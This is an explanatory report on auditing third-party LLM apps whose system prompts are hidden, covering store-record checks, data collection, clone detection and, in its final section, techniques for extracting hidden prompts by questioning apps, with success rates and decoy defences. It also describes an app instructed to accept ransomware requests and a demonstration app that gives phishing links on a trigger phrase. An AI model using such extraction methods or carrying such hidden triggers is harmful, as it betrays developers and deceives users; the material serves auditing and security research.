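# Auditing third-party LLM applications when their system prompts are hidden

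## What a system prompt does and who can read it

A third-party LLM application is a product that a developer builds on a large language model (LLM), usually one that another company trained. The developer usually writes a system prompt instead of training a model. The system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that the hosting platform gives the model before the user's first message. The same model can act as a maths tutor, a legal helper or a fictional companion, depending on its system prompt. Auditors want to know whether these applications are safe, secure and honest with their users. Researchers and regulators outside the company can try an application, but they often cannot read its system prompt.

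*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system prompt as the developer's main way of turning a general model into a specific product. The prompt sets the model's persona and scope, what it should refuse, and whose interests come first. Lin and colleagues argue that even a carefully trained model can mislead people if its instructions call for it. They cite a Shanghai case in which a court sent two developers to prison after finding that they had written and altered system prompts, for profit, to get a companion app to bypass its ethical constraints. They interpret the ruling to mean that whoever controls the prompt bears legal responsibility.

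### The parts of an app

Many of these applications sit in app stores, platforms that host and list them much as a phone's store lists phone apps. OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze are examples, and so are FlowGPT and Character.AI. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, collected apps from six stores and wrote the structure of an app as

A = (M, K, [S])

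M is the app's metadata, including its name, author, ID, description and instructions. K is the set of knowledge files, which are documents the developer uploads for the model to consult. S is a connection to an outside service, written in square brackets because it is optional. S is a pair, (sc, pp), where the schema sc describes the data the service collects and how the app uses the service, and pp is the service's privacy policy. On the GPT Store, these connections are called actions, and an app's action schema is the machine-readable record of what the app sends out.

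The formula does not include the base model, the general language model that generates the answers. The platform supplies this model and can replace it. When OpenAI retires a model, it moves custom GPTs (its name for the apps in its store) to a similar current one, according to its help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Creating and editing GPTs*. An app's answers can therefore change without any edits by its developer, and a test result from January may describe a combination of instructions and model that no longer exists.

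The store description of a hypothetical travel assistant reads, "Finds the best hotel for your budget, anywhere." Its instructions read, "Recommend our partner chain first. Offer other hotels only if the user asks twice. Do not mention the partnership." A knowledge file holds city guides, and an action passes the traveller's dates and destination to a booking service. Someone who asks for a cheap room in Lisbon gets three hotels from one chain and has no reason to suspect that the assistant favours it.

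OpenAI distinguishes an app's user-facing fields from its instructions. The user-facing fields are the name, description and sample questions, which determine how the app appears to others and how easily people find it. The instructions define what the app should do and avoid, and they apply to every conversation. The developer fills in both.

Researchers use "metadata" inconsistently, so a claim to have the metadata of thousands of apps does not establish whether they have the instructions, the text that matters most. Hou and colleagues count instructions as metadata, but they drew their GPT Store records from a public dataset that was also described as metadata and did not include instructions. In *LLM App Store Analysis*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) classify instructions and knowledge files as "raw data" and reserve "metadata" for information that helps users find and compare apps,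 including the description.

### Four parties and what each can see

Besides the developer, the platform and the user there is the outside auditor, meaning a researcher, regulator or other examiner with no access beyond what users or the public have. For an app in the GPT Store, their access looks like this:

| Party | Description | Instructions | Knowledge files | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
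| Developer | Writes it | Writes them | Uploads them | Cannot read individual users' chats |
| Platform | Yes | Yes, it stores and runs them | Yes | Holds them |
| User | Yes | No | Only what the answers or citations reveal | Their own |
| Outside auditor | Yes | No, unless an attempt at recovery succeeds | As for users | Only the test chats they start |

OpenAI does not let builders view the conversations people have with their GPTs, so a developer can test an app in a preview window but will not see it go wrong with a real customer. OpenAI, as the platform, sees more than anyone else, but it says it neither audits nor controls how outside services use or store the data they receive.

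Auditors' one advantage over ordinary users is automation. Hou and colleagues collected store listings with a scraper and fetched action schemas through the GPT Store's API. An auditor using these methods on the travel assistant might learn exactly which personal details go to the booking service and still know nothing about the hotel chain.

The developer also does not see every instruction the model receives. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model's provider sets baseline rules that nobody below can override, developers add instructions beneath those rules, and users' preferences and requests come last. If a system-level instruction tells the model to avoid content about real public figures, the model should refuse a student's request for an essay on Taylor Swift. The people who write these layers do not see all of one another's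 constraints. An auditor with a perfect copy of the developer's text therefore has only one layer of several. When the travel assistant declines a question, the cause may be a provider's rule that the developer has never read.

### Published, recovered or missing

Some developers publish their system prompts. Others keep them hidden, but persistent questioning can get some of these apps to repeat or paraphrase their prompts, a technique known as prompt recovery. For the remaining apps, nobody outside the developer has the text.

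Some LLM app stores display more of their apps' instructions than others. In 2024, Hou and colleagues found that FlowGPT let developers choose whether to share their instructions with users. They checked each app's page on Poe and found the instructions on only some of them. A minority of Character.AI's apps showed theirs, and very few on Coze did. Cici, a ByteDance platform for virtual characters, asked developers for only a name and a description, and the researchers collected no instructions there.

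The GPT Store did not show apps' instructions directly, so the researchers used what they call reverse engineering. The work was very slow because they had to limit the number of interactions to stay within OpenAI's usage policies. An app that appears in their data without instructions may have resisted questioning, or the researchers may never have reached it. "Not recovered" means only that they had not succeeded by a certain date, and a better-funded team could recover many of the missing instructions.

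OpenAI offers three permission levels for sharing a GPT: people can chat with it, view its settings, or edit it. Publication in the GPT Store does not support the level that lets people view settings, so the platform keeps the instructions hidden even if the developer would gladly show them to every user. That developer would have to post them somewhere else.

OpenAI is winding down the store. It plans to retire custom GPTs and move their makers to plugins, which combine reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, although existing ones still work. Affected Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create GPTs on October 26, 2026. Standard retirement for these workspaces is scheduled for December 11, or for February 11, 2027 if they are under the US government's FedRAMP security programme or have an approved deferral.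 Most of the published research examined custom GPTs, but the auditing problem will outlast them because plugins also bundle instructions, files and connections.

### Why developers hide the text, and a security objection

The most obvious reason to hide a system prompt is to prevent copying. Hou and colleagues compare the prompt to an app's source code. Anyone who has the prompt of a simple app has most of what they need to rebuild it. Zhao and colleagues list such cloning among the risks of LLM app stores because it infringes on the original developer's rights and may leave users with a worse or less secure imitation.

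The other common reason for keeping system prompts secret is to prevent attacks. A person who knows the rules can write inputs designed to get around them, a technique called prompt injection. Neumann and colleagues find that providers and researchers give both reasons for secrecy, and also say that it helps preserve safety constraints. Many models are instructed to refuse when a user asks for their prompt.

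OWASP, a community of security practitioners known for its ranked lists of software risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It gives the example of a bank whose chatbot has a daily transaction limit of $5,000 written into its prompt. An attacker who reads the prompt learns the limit and may try to persuade the model to ignore it. OWASP considers the leak less serious than the bank's reliance on a language model to enforce the limit. A separate system that checks every transfer would enforce it even if the attacker had read the prompt. OWASP also advises keeping passwords out of the prompt. Hiding the exact wording would not help much, because attackers can work out many of the rules by using the app and watching how it responds.

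The later edition of the list, which OWASP (2026) checked against thousands of real incidents, keeps this position and widens it. The entry is now called "Hidden Context Exposure", according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti. It covers everything the model is given that the user does not see, such as tool descriptions and policy text fetched from a database, and developers should assume that outsiders can discover all of it. The new edition also gives developers some reason for secrecy, since exposure amplifies other attacks by revealing the app's rules, which makes prompt injection more precise.

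Practice does not yet follow this advice. A July 2026 advisory in a public vulnerability database, OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), reported that ordinary users of Open WebUI, a chat interface, could read the system prompts that an administrator had set. It rates the flaw as medium severity (6.5 on the standard scale), with a high impact on confidentiality, and cites OWASP's 2025 entry in support. The advisory is partly compatible with the advice, because an administrator who relied on an access restriction is entitled to have it work, even if nothing dangerous should have depended on it.

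The security case for hiding system prompts is weaker than developers tend to assume, though it still has some force, and OWASP's argument doesn't address the worry about copying. Lin and colleagues accept both motives as partly legitimate, but neither explains why the travel assistant's developer hides the line about the partner chain. That line would not help a rival or an attacker, and the developer hides it because customers would object. An outsider cannot tell this motive from the other two. Neumann and colleagues note that some companies publish their prompts voluntarily, and there are proposals to show prompts to auditors without making them public.

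### Static checks, behavioural tests and coverage

A static check examines an app's texts, files or records without running the app. For the travel assistant, an auditor with the instructions could search them for hotel chain names or check them for contradictions with the description. An auditor without them could still compare the action schema with the booking service's privacy policy. A behavioural test sends the app inputs and judges the outputs. For example, an auditor could ask for a room in fifty cities and count how often the same chain comes first. Hou and colleagues call these methods static and dynamic analysis.

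Reading the instructions is quick, and a single line can reveal what the developer intended, but the model may not obey it. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about what these instructions can achieve. Some studies reported fewer unsafe outputs, while others reported models that stayed unsafe despite explicit directives. An instruction to favour one chain is therefore good evidence of what the developer wanted but weaker evidence of what travellers were told.

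Every check also has a coverage, the share of apps in a population on which an examiner could run it:

coverage = apps that have the material the check needs ÷ all apps in the population

Of the 786,036 apps that Hou and colleagues collected, 91.67% had a description, but only 7.29% had instructions that the researchers could read or recover. An auditor could therefore scan the descriptions of most apps, but could compare descriptions with instructions, the check that would catch the travel assistant, for at most about one app in fourteen.

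## Scanning app-store records: which checks need the instructions

The figure of one readable app in fourteen comes from an audit by Hou and colleagues, based mainly on store records. They collected the apps over five months, released a first account in July 2024 and published a longer version at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They looked first for misleading descriptions and undeclared data collection, then for harmful material in instructions, and finally for apps that would write malware or phishing messages on request.

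How much of this they could do in each store depended on how many instructions they could get there.

| Store | Apps | Apps with instructions | Share | Where the instructions came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.46% | Questioning the apps |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 72.74% | Developers who chose to share them |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 36.65% | Public app pages |
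| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | 2.87% | Public listings on its Chinese and global sites |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0 | 0% | None available |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.80% | Public listings found by keyword search |
| All six | 786,036 | 57,317 | 7.29% | |

FlowGPT supplied 4% of the apps but 44% of the readable instructions, while the GPT Store supplied 84% of the apps and 40% of the instructions. Results based on instructions therefore heavily overrepresent FlowGPT, and within FlowGPT they reflect the developers who were willing to publish their instructions.

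The texts also differ in reliability. Developers published the ones from FlowGPT and Poe themselves, but a GPT asked for its instructions can generate a plausible but false prompt. The researchers checked the answers for consistency and threw out refusals, but they report no error rate for the recovered texts. The Character.AI sample leans towards harmful content by design. That store does not list all its apps, so the researchers found these 7,050 by searching for 232 keywords from their own dictionary of toxic words.

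### What each check needs

Hou and colleagues ran six kinds of check on this collection. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (Xie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) added two checks for impersonation, using almost the same set of apps. Squatting means giving an app the same or nearly the same name as a popular one, and cloning means copying what another app does.

| Check | Input | If the input is missing |
|---|---|---|
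| Does the description match the instructions? | Both texts | The check cannot run |
| Do the instructions contain harmful material? | Instructions | An auditor can scan the description, which shows only the harm a developer advertises |
| Does the app take data it has not declared? | Action schema and privacy policy | The check cannot run |
| Does the developer's web domain have a bad record? | An author name that is a domain | The check cannot run |
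| Do the knowledge files contain harmful material? | The files | An auditor may know that files exist but not what they hold |
| Will the app produce harmful output on request? | The running app, plus some way to choose which apps to test | The test still works, but an auditor must choose apps without knowing their instructions |
| Is the app squatting on a popular name? | App names | Rarely a problem, since stores display names |
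| Is the app a clone? | Descriptions or instructions of both apps | Without instructions, only copied descriptions show up |

### Comparing descriptions with instructions

To find misleading descriptions, Hou and colleagues gave both texts to Llama3-8B, a small open language model from Meta. They asked it to score the match from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly aligned) and give a reason. The score depended on whether the texts concerned the same task and agreed in detail, and the researchers supplied examples for each 0.1 step. If the model gave no usable answer in three attempts, a person reviewed the case.

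They could do this for 44,549 apps: 24,796 from FlowGPT, 12,234 from the GPT Store, 5,862 from Poe and 1,657 from Character.AI. The model scored 34.6% of them (15,414 apps) below 0.6, the cut-off for inconsistency, although Hou and colleagues gave the count as 15,146 in their 2024 version.

The FlowGPT app "New AI" is the clearest example of why an auditor needs both the description and the instructions. Its description is a greeting in broken English, with a claim that a character called Xarin is very good. A search of that text for harmful words would find nothing. The other record-based checks would very probably have found nothing either, because FlowGPT apps had no action schemas to examine and only three FlowGPT authors in the collection used a web domain as their name. The instructions require Xarin to accept harmful or dangerous requests, and they name ransomware and code for flooding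 a target with traffic. Anyone comparing the two texts can see the mismatch within seconds, but would still need to run the app to learn whether the base model complies with such requests.

Most mismatches are more mundane than this. The most common reasons for a low score included mismatched details (2,098 apps) and missing information (1,440). An app called "Book Summary" promises to summarise books and answer questions about them, but its instructions consist only of the word "hello". It probably works about as well as the base model alone. The researchers attribute such cases to oversight, inexperience or experimentation, and report that the model classified relatively few mismatches as intentionally malicious. The phrase "misleading descriptions" in the paper's abstract is therefore a harsh name for the whole group.

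Hou and colleagues report that the tool has a false positive rate of about 7%. If this means that the tool wrongly flags 7% of the apps whose texts match, and if it misses no real mismatches, about 2,200 of the 15,414 flags, or one in seven, are wrong. They do not report how many mismatches the tool misses.

A mismatch is still a reason to look more closely at an app. The detectors for harmful instructions flagged 56.97% of the mismatched apps, about twice the rate for all apps with instructions. Some of that difference may come from the mix of stores, since FlowGPT supplied more than half of the apps in the comparison and has an unusually large share of adult content.

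### Searching the instructions for harmful material

Hou and colleagues ran two detectors on the 57,317 sets of instructions. The first, Llama3-8B, scored each text from 0 to 1 in 14 categories, such as hate, self-harm, violence, spam and gambling. Some texts got no valid result, so the researchers labelled ten of them by hand and gave these to the model as guidance. The second detector was a list of 31,783 words in eight languages, which the researchers compiled from store policies and public lists and then had GPT-4o extend and translate.

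Both thresholds were low. The model flagged an app if its 14 scores added up to 0.6 or more, so a score of 0.1 in each of six categories was enough. About a third of the apps it flagged had a total of 1 or less, out of a possible 14. The word list flagged any text with at least two listed words, and the fifteen words it matched most often include "love", "power" and "fight". Word matching also cannot distinguish an instruction to describe violence from an instruction to avoid it.

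The researchers dealt with this by requiring both detectors to agree:

- the model flagged 23,505 apps
- the word list flagged 23,985
- both flagged 15,996, which became the study's count of apps with "malicious intent"
- at least one flagged 31,494

They then checked 374 randomly chosen results by hand and found 92.51% of them correct. The sample appears to come from the apps that both detectors flagged. In that case, roughly 1,200 of the 15,996 flags are mistaken, and the accuracy figure does not measure how many harmful apps were left out because only one detector flagged them. On its own, the model wrongly flagged 12.43% of harmless texts and missed 2.37% of harmful ones. The word list had slightly higher rates of both errors.

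These detectors measure content, so their results can't support a claim of "malicious intent". FlowGPT permits adult material as long as the developer marks it. The researchers collected 11,462 apps with this mark and public instructions, and flagged 77.86% of them. If they applied the same rule throughout, these apps number about 8,900, more than half of the 15,996. A developer who labels an app as adult is not hiding anything from its users, which is the opposite of what happened with "New AI".

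The study's behavioural test also depended on the instructions. Hou and colleagues searched for 232 keywords related to cyberattacks and disinformation in the 31,494 apps that either detector had flagged, then sent the matching apps plain requests without trying to get around safeguards. They found 616 that could carry out at least one kind of harmful task. The 2024 version of the paper calls these apps vulnerable, and the later version says they have "backdoors". An app was unlikely to enter this test if the researchers had never obtained its instructions. The appendix gives an example of the kind of app this can miss, a FlowGPT app with hidden instructions that readily wrote malicious code when the researchers asked for it.

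### What an action schema reveals

Store records are much more informative about data collection. In 2024 anyone could download the schema of a GPT's actions without opening the app. Wu, Jaff and colleagues used these schemas to examine 119,274 GPTs and the 4,592 distinct actions in them (*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, 2025).

Ultimate Travel Planner, one of Wu and colleagues' examples, is a real app like the travel assistant. Its manifest, the file that defines the app for the platform, gives the app's name, description, sample questions and tools, but only the type and ID of a knowledge file. The fields that Wu and colleagues describe do not include the instructions. The action schema names the travel search service Kayak and lists the addresses the app can call and the items it sends, with a short plain-language explanation of each item.

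The schemas are hard to compare because their descriptions are written in ordinary language. One developer asks for "city, state" and another asks in French for the name of a municipality. Wu and colleagues started from the data types that Android uses for phone apps, had three people label 1,000 descriptions, and expanded the list to 145 types. GPT-4o then classified the remaining descriptions. Reviewers checked 2,013 of its decisions and found that 91.53% of the types were right. It did worst on descriptions that were empty, ambiguous or about several things.

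Wu and colleagues studied the data that actions collect without having any GPT's instructions. Nearly half of the actions collected five or more data items, and a fifth collected ten or more. Only 4.6% of GPTs had actions. Of those, 9.1% (about 500 apps, or 0.4% of the collection) had one that collected passwords, access keys or other credentials, which OpenAI prohibits. One task manager collected users' raw names and passwords, and its stated reason was a login method that normally works without them.

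A schema does not show whether an app needs the data it takes. Suppose the travel assistant's schema has a required field for date of birth. An airline may need that to issue a ticket, but a hotel search does not. The description might show whether the app offers ticketing or hotel search, but whether the assistant asks for the date only when someone books, or demands it even from people who are just looking, depends on the instructions.

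Free-text fields are harder still to check. A schema may list a field called "query" that accepts any text. Two developers can use this same schema, but one may instruct the model to enter only the city, while the other may instruct it to paste in everything the user has written.

Wu and colleagues found a similar case in Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggests recipes. Its recipe action received the user's ingredients and food preferences, while its advertising action received the whole request, including details about the user's health. The researchers could call this excessive because they knew what the app was for and had watched it work. Another GPT sent users' chest X-rays to an outside server. X-rays are very sensitive data, but the app's purpose was to analyse them for pneumonia, so it needed them.

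Hou and colleagues compared schemas with privacy policies instead of judging whether each action needed the data. They looked for 32 sensitive types of data and reported that 29.27% of actions "over-collect", which here means that the schema lists something the policy does not declare. A company could therefore take far more than it needs and still pass the test by declaring all of it. Some of the results also look doubtful. The study lists a data service of the US National Park Service among the worst offenders, for items that include video, photos and audio. A parks service is more likely to send such material to users than to collect it from them, so the tool may have counted data the service sends as data it collects.

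Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison and got a much worse result. Only 5.8% of actions had policies that covered everything the action collected. The two figures are compatible because Wu and colleagues checked many more types of data and failed an action for a single undeclared item. They describe the 5.8% as clear disclosure, but they seem to have counted vague wording too, since their list of consistent actions includes one with twenty items that its policy covers only in general terms. Their tool also tended to err against developers. In a test sample, about 13% of the inconsistencies it reported were wrong, while it missed very few real ones.

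More than a third of the policies appeared under several different actions. Of the most repeated ones, a third belonged to some other service, such as GitHub or Google, and 27% were empty. Some developers had probably not thought about data at all. Nearly 2% of GPTs with actions included one called OpenAI Profile, which OpenAI had used as an example on the page where people create GPTs. Wu and colleagues suspect that many developers added it by accident, but an auditor can't tell from the schema alone whether they did.

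Schemas can also be incomplete. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed data that an action collects only while it runs. They found two actions that could load further actions from other companies, and a schema does not have to list the data those collect.

### Domains and knowledge files

Two other checks in the six-store study didn't need the apps' instructions, but neither helped much. Some developers use a web domain as their author name, and Hou and colleagues ran 7,623 of these domains through VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus scanners. A flagged domain was a poor indicator of problems in that developer's apps.

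Knowledge files could be more revealing, since they may contain anything a developer chooses to upload. As a demonstration, the researchers built a GPT Store app with a list of phishing sites in its files, then deleted it afterwards. It worked as a task manager for ordinary users but gave an address from the list to anyone who typed an agreed phrase. Finding a real app of this kind from outside would be difficult. The researchers identified 192,714 files in 45,690 GPTs but could download only the 559 in CSV, a plain table format.

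### Copied names and copied apps

Squatting is the easiest of these problems to look for because a store displays its apps' names. Xie and colleagues took the 1,000 top GPTs from an outside ranking and generated variations on their names by changing capitalization and punctuation, rearranging words, and adding emojis or words such as "pro". They found 5,834 apps with suspicious names this way.

A similar name is weak evidence of impersonation. "Prompt Engineer" appeared 214 times in the data, and it is hard to say that anyone owns the name. When the researchers removed very common names, 654 of the 1,000 remained and the number of suspicious apps fell to 2,871. They also inspected a sample of 347 squatting apps by hand and found that 18.7% broke store policies, mostly by steering users towards sexual, violent or illegal content. These violations are separate from impersonation, since an app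 can imitate another without breaking any content rule.

For cloning, Xie and colleagues first searched for identical texts. Cici offered no instructions long enough to compare closely. The other five stores gave these results:

| Store | Apps | Apps with identical descriptions | Apps with identical instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 662,294 | 7,570 | 36 |
| FlowGPT | 34,271 | 944 | 784 |
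| Poe | 16,544 | 210 | 185 |
| Coze | 51,912 | 0 | 33 |
| Character.AI | 7,048 | 40 | 20 |

It would be easy to conclude that GPT developers copy each other's descriptions and write their own instructions. The numbers cannot support that. To spot a copied set of instructions, an auditor needs the text of both apps, so low coverage does its damage twice:

chance of having both texts ≈ coverage × coverage

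With coverage of 3.46%, the chance of having the instructions for both GPTs in a pair is about 0.12%, or one in 800. On FlowGPT it is 53%. These figures assume that success in extracting one app's instructions is unrelated to success with its copy, though the same questions may well work on both. Even so, the gap between 36 and 784 mostly reflects how many instructions the researchers could read in each store. Xie and colleagues report identical instructions as a share of all apps in each store, 0.01% for the GPT Store, which treats apps with missing instructions as if they were original.

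They also looked for near-copies, using a measure of how many single-character edits turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

A score of at least 0.95 counted as suspicious, which allows about 25 edits in a text of 500 characters. Of 42,544 apps with long enough instructions, 1,637 had a near-copy. A second method compared meaning to catch reworded copies and found 2,113 apps. It could not handle instructions over 512 bytes, so it compared only 12,048 apps. Carefully written prompts, the kind most worth stealing, will often be longer than 512 bytes.

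Matching instructions do not always mean theft. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) excluded pairs by the same developer, who may reuse a text, and still found 119 pairs of very similar instructions. It also notes that many GPTs have instructions of only a few characters, which can match by chance.

When the instructions are missing, an auditor can try to recognise a clone by its answers. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, put the same questions to an original app and a suspected copy and measured how similar the answers were. Two unrelated medical apps will also give similar answers to a medical question, so they subtracted the similarity between the original and an unrelated app in the same field:

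gap = similarity to the suspect − similarity to the unrelated app

A gap above zero on most questions points to a clone. Chen and colleagues tested this on 288,000 answers, using copies they made themselves by paraphrasing the original prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the method scored 0.876 when both apps ran on the same base model and averaged 0.725 when the models differed. The method is easy to defeat in some cases. On one task with very short answers, adding one sentence asking for a formal tone reduced the score from 0.978 to 0.547.

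Chen and colleagues recommend asking at least 25 questions and collecting three answers to each, which is practical for confirming a suspicion about one app. Doing this for all 785,129 apps in the cloning study would take about 59 million messages, and someone would still have to decide which apps to compare. The researchers present the method as a way to verify clones, so suspected clones have to be found by other means.

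Auditing is simpler when developers publish everything. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) compared public repositories of tools and reusable instructions for AI agents. People could inspect the suspected copies by hand, and they confirmed that true clones were concentrated among the pairs with high similarity scores.

### When flagged apps disappear from the store

Hou and colleagues reported 2,587 potentially problematic apps to the GPT Store. By the time they submitted the later version of their paper, 1,643 of the apps (63.5%) were gone. They take this as a sign that their work was effective.

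The removal of 63.5% of the reported apps is good evidence that the reports had consequences, because ordinary turnover is too low to explain it. During the five months of data collection, 5,462 apps disappeared, less than 1% of the collection, and the researchers attribute only 132 of those disappearances to likely policy violations. OpenAI acknowledged the reports and said it would investigate. Its reviewers could also have checked the findings against the full instructions.

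The removals are weaker evidence that the individual findings were correct. The paper gives no reasons for them and does not identify which checks had flagged the removed apps. OpenAI may have confirmed a violation, acted as a precaution, or found a different fault. Some developers may have withdrawn their own apps. The 944 apps that remained are just as hard to interpret, since OpenAI may have cleared them or not yet reviewed them. Calculating the detectors' accuracy would require OpenAI's decision on each app and the reason for it.

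Outside researchers may struggle even to deliver such a list. In *GPT Store Security Findings*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, an unnamed research team says it has found GPTs with mismatched descriptions, excessive data collection and malicious instructions, and asks whom to contact. The person who replied suggests trying OpenAI's public bug bounty programme and offers to check whether it has a section for problems with GPTs.

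## Recovering hidden instructions by questioning the app

Hou and colleagues obtained the instructions of 22,961 GPTs by asking the apps for them. This can work because a model receives its system prompt as ordinary text just before the user's message, so it can quote or summarise the prompt as it would anything the user typed. The model's training, a platform filter, or a request for secrecy in the prompt itself may prevent this.

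### Ways of asking

An auditor usually begins by asking the app directly for an exact copy of its system prompt. If the app refuses, the auditor can hide the request inside a harmless-looking language task. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* adds a fallback for apps that refuse this too. The auditor asks the app over several turns what it does and how, then asks it to help write instructions for a chatbot with the same features. The result is a reconstruction, which may share little of the developer's wording.

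An auditor can also try to infer a hidden prompt without asking for it. In a blog post about the paper *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Willison describes output2prompt, which trains a separate model to guess hidden prompts from an app's answers to ordinary questions. These answers won't reflect a rule that none of the questions triggers. The travel assistant offers other hotels only to people who ask twice, so a set of single questions would never reveal that rule.

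Many developers tell the model to keep its instructions secret, and the model often reveals them anyway. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked for the reason inside three small open models. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 secrecy instructions and 200 extraction requests, which gave 200,000 cases for each model. They then measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes the next word:

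defence share = attention to the secrecy instruction ÷ (attention to the secrecy instruction + attention to the user's request)

The share of attention on the secrecy instruction tended to be lower when extraction succeeded, starting with the first word of the reply. Yang and colleagues call this "attention drift". In their explanation, the user's words score slightly higher for relevance than the secrecy instruction because the model is composing an answer to the user. The exponential function that converts these scores into attention turns the small lead into a large one. They built a defence that pushes attention back to the secrecy instruction, and it reduced leakage. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because they also trained the defence to produce refusals.

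### What the success rates count

Four studies measured how often questioning works on real apps. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,000 GPTs, giving priority to those that could analyse data, run code or handle files. The study of 10,000 GPTs divided a third-party site's list of 100,000 into three groups by number of conversations and sampled at random from each. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (Wu, Wu and Zheng, 2025) tested the top-ranked GPTs in each store category, about 96 apps judging by the percentages it reports. Yang and colleagues selected 200 apps from each of six platforms: the GPT Store, Poe, Coze, and three Chinese platforms run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

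| Study | Apps | Date | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | 1,000 GPTs | 2024 | The researchers judged from the replies that the prompt had leaked | 92% |
| *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* | 10,000 GPTs | July to October 2024 | The reply contained the stock sentence that opens every GPT's instructions | 98.8% |
| Wu, Wu and Zheng | About 96 top-ranked GPTs | 2025 | The app output its prompt as requested | 80.2% with a basic request |
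| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 apps on six platforms | 2026 | The developer confirmed the text, or at least 7 of 10 replies agreed and two reviewers accepted it | 81.0% to 93.5%, depending on the platform |

Yang and colleagues' counts add up to 1,064 of the 1,200 apps, or 88.7%. They replaced the platforms' names with letters, so a reader cannot tell which rate belongs to the GPT Store.

The 98.8% partly reflects the researchers' persistence. They made up to ten attempts with direct requests, which worked on 9,515 GPTs, and then up to ten with disguised requests, which worked on another 161. These scripted attempts alone would have reached 96.8%. The researchers then rewrote the requests by hand for the other 324 GPTs and succeeded with 217. They also produced acceptable reconstructions for 54 of the remaining 107, but did not count these in the 98.8%.

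Wu, Wu and Zheng also recovered instructions from more apps when they went beyond a basic request, which had worked on 80.2%. They tried twelve other techniques on the apps that had refused. Three well-known ones failed every time, but putting many examples ahead of the request worked on 84.2% of these apps. If both percentages come from the same set of 96 apps, the two requests together succeeded on about 97%.

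The researchers chose their apps differently and made different numbers of attempts, so these figures do not show that apps became better or worse at protecting their instructions between 2024 and 2026. Popular apps may also have more protection. Only 21.5% of the 10,000 GPTs had an explicit secrecy instruction, compared with about 52% of the leaking apps in Yang and colleagues' sample.

### Checking that the text is genuine

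A reply that looks like a system prompt may be incomplete or invented. The stock-sentence test is weak protection against this because OpenAI puts the same sentence at the start of every GPT's instructions, and some of the researchers' requests quoted part of it. A model could repeat the sentence and make up the rest.

The researchers therefore took 500 of the GPTs that had answered direct requests and extracted each one's instructions three times, using different requests. For 80.5% of them, the versions were more than 90% similar on three measures of wording and meaning. Some of the others differed because the replies also contained OpenAI's own instructions for built-in tools. The versions agreed less for the 161 GPTs that had needed a disguised request. The meaning matched closely for 148 of them, but the sequence of words matched for only 111. Some of these GPTs left out their secrecy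 instructions but revealed the rest.

Asking the same question repeatedly is a good way to expose random invention, since a model is unlikely to invent the same long text several times, but it cannot expose a mistake or omission that recurs. Yang and colleagues' rule of seven matching replies out of ten has this weakness, and their two reviewers had no original prompt to compare the replies with. Confirmation by the developer is much better evidence, but the team contacted only 368 developers, so most of their 1,064 cases probably rest on repetition and review.

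A developer can also instruct an app to answer requests for its prompt with a decoy. Wu, Wu and Zheng added such an instruction, with a bland decoy, to copies of real GPTs, and the success rate of their best extraction method fell from 96.3% to zero. A more convincing decoy could fool an auditor, because the app would return the same text each time. However, when Yang and colleagues tested a simple decoy on small open models, the models still revealed much of the real prompt. The two studies used different models and worded their decoys differently, which may explain the conflicting results.

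Another check is to build a second app from the recovered text and compare its answers with the original's. Researchers in the study of 10,000 GPTs did this for 50 of the 217 texts that had required manual work. They asked both apps the original's sample questions. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the original's answers and the copy's averaged 0.814. Two answers from the original to the same question averaged 0.825, so the copies seem almost perfect.

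This comparison lacks a control because each copy had the original's name and description as well as the recovered instructions, and the researchers do not report how a copy with only the name and description would have scored. The measure also poorly distinguishes good copies from bad ones. The researchers rejected about half of the reconstructions for the 107 most resistant GPTs as poor, yet the full set averaged 0.768, against 0.808 for the originals compared with themselves. Sample questions are unlikely to reveal unusual rules. For example, a copy of the travel assistant without the line "Do not mention the partnership" could answer every sample question exactly as the original does.

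The most reliable way to check an extraction method is to run it on an app whose prompt the auditor already knows. Wu, Wu and Zheng loaded recovered prompts into their own GPTs, ran the same extraction methods on them, and report that the output accurately matched what they had entered. *Just Ask* (2026) reports full or near-complete recovery from 41 commercial models using an automated method. These are general models, so the result may not apply to store apps.

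A recovered prompt can score high on similarity and still lack an important instruction. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) compared several extraction methods and found that some scored well on shared words but recovered mainly filler and generic formatting, missing the prompt's logic. Suppose the travel assistant's full instructions run to 2,000 characters. The line about not mentioning the partnership, one of the most useful to an auditor looking for deception, is 31 characters long, so a copy without it would score 0.98 on the edit-based similarity measure that Xie and colleagues used for clones.

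An accurate copy of the prompt can also go out of date when the developer edits the app. Checking whether a disclosed prompt is the one in use is a separate problem, and researchers have developed statistical tests for it.

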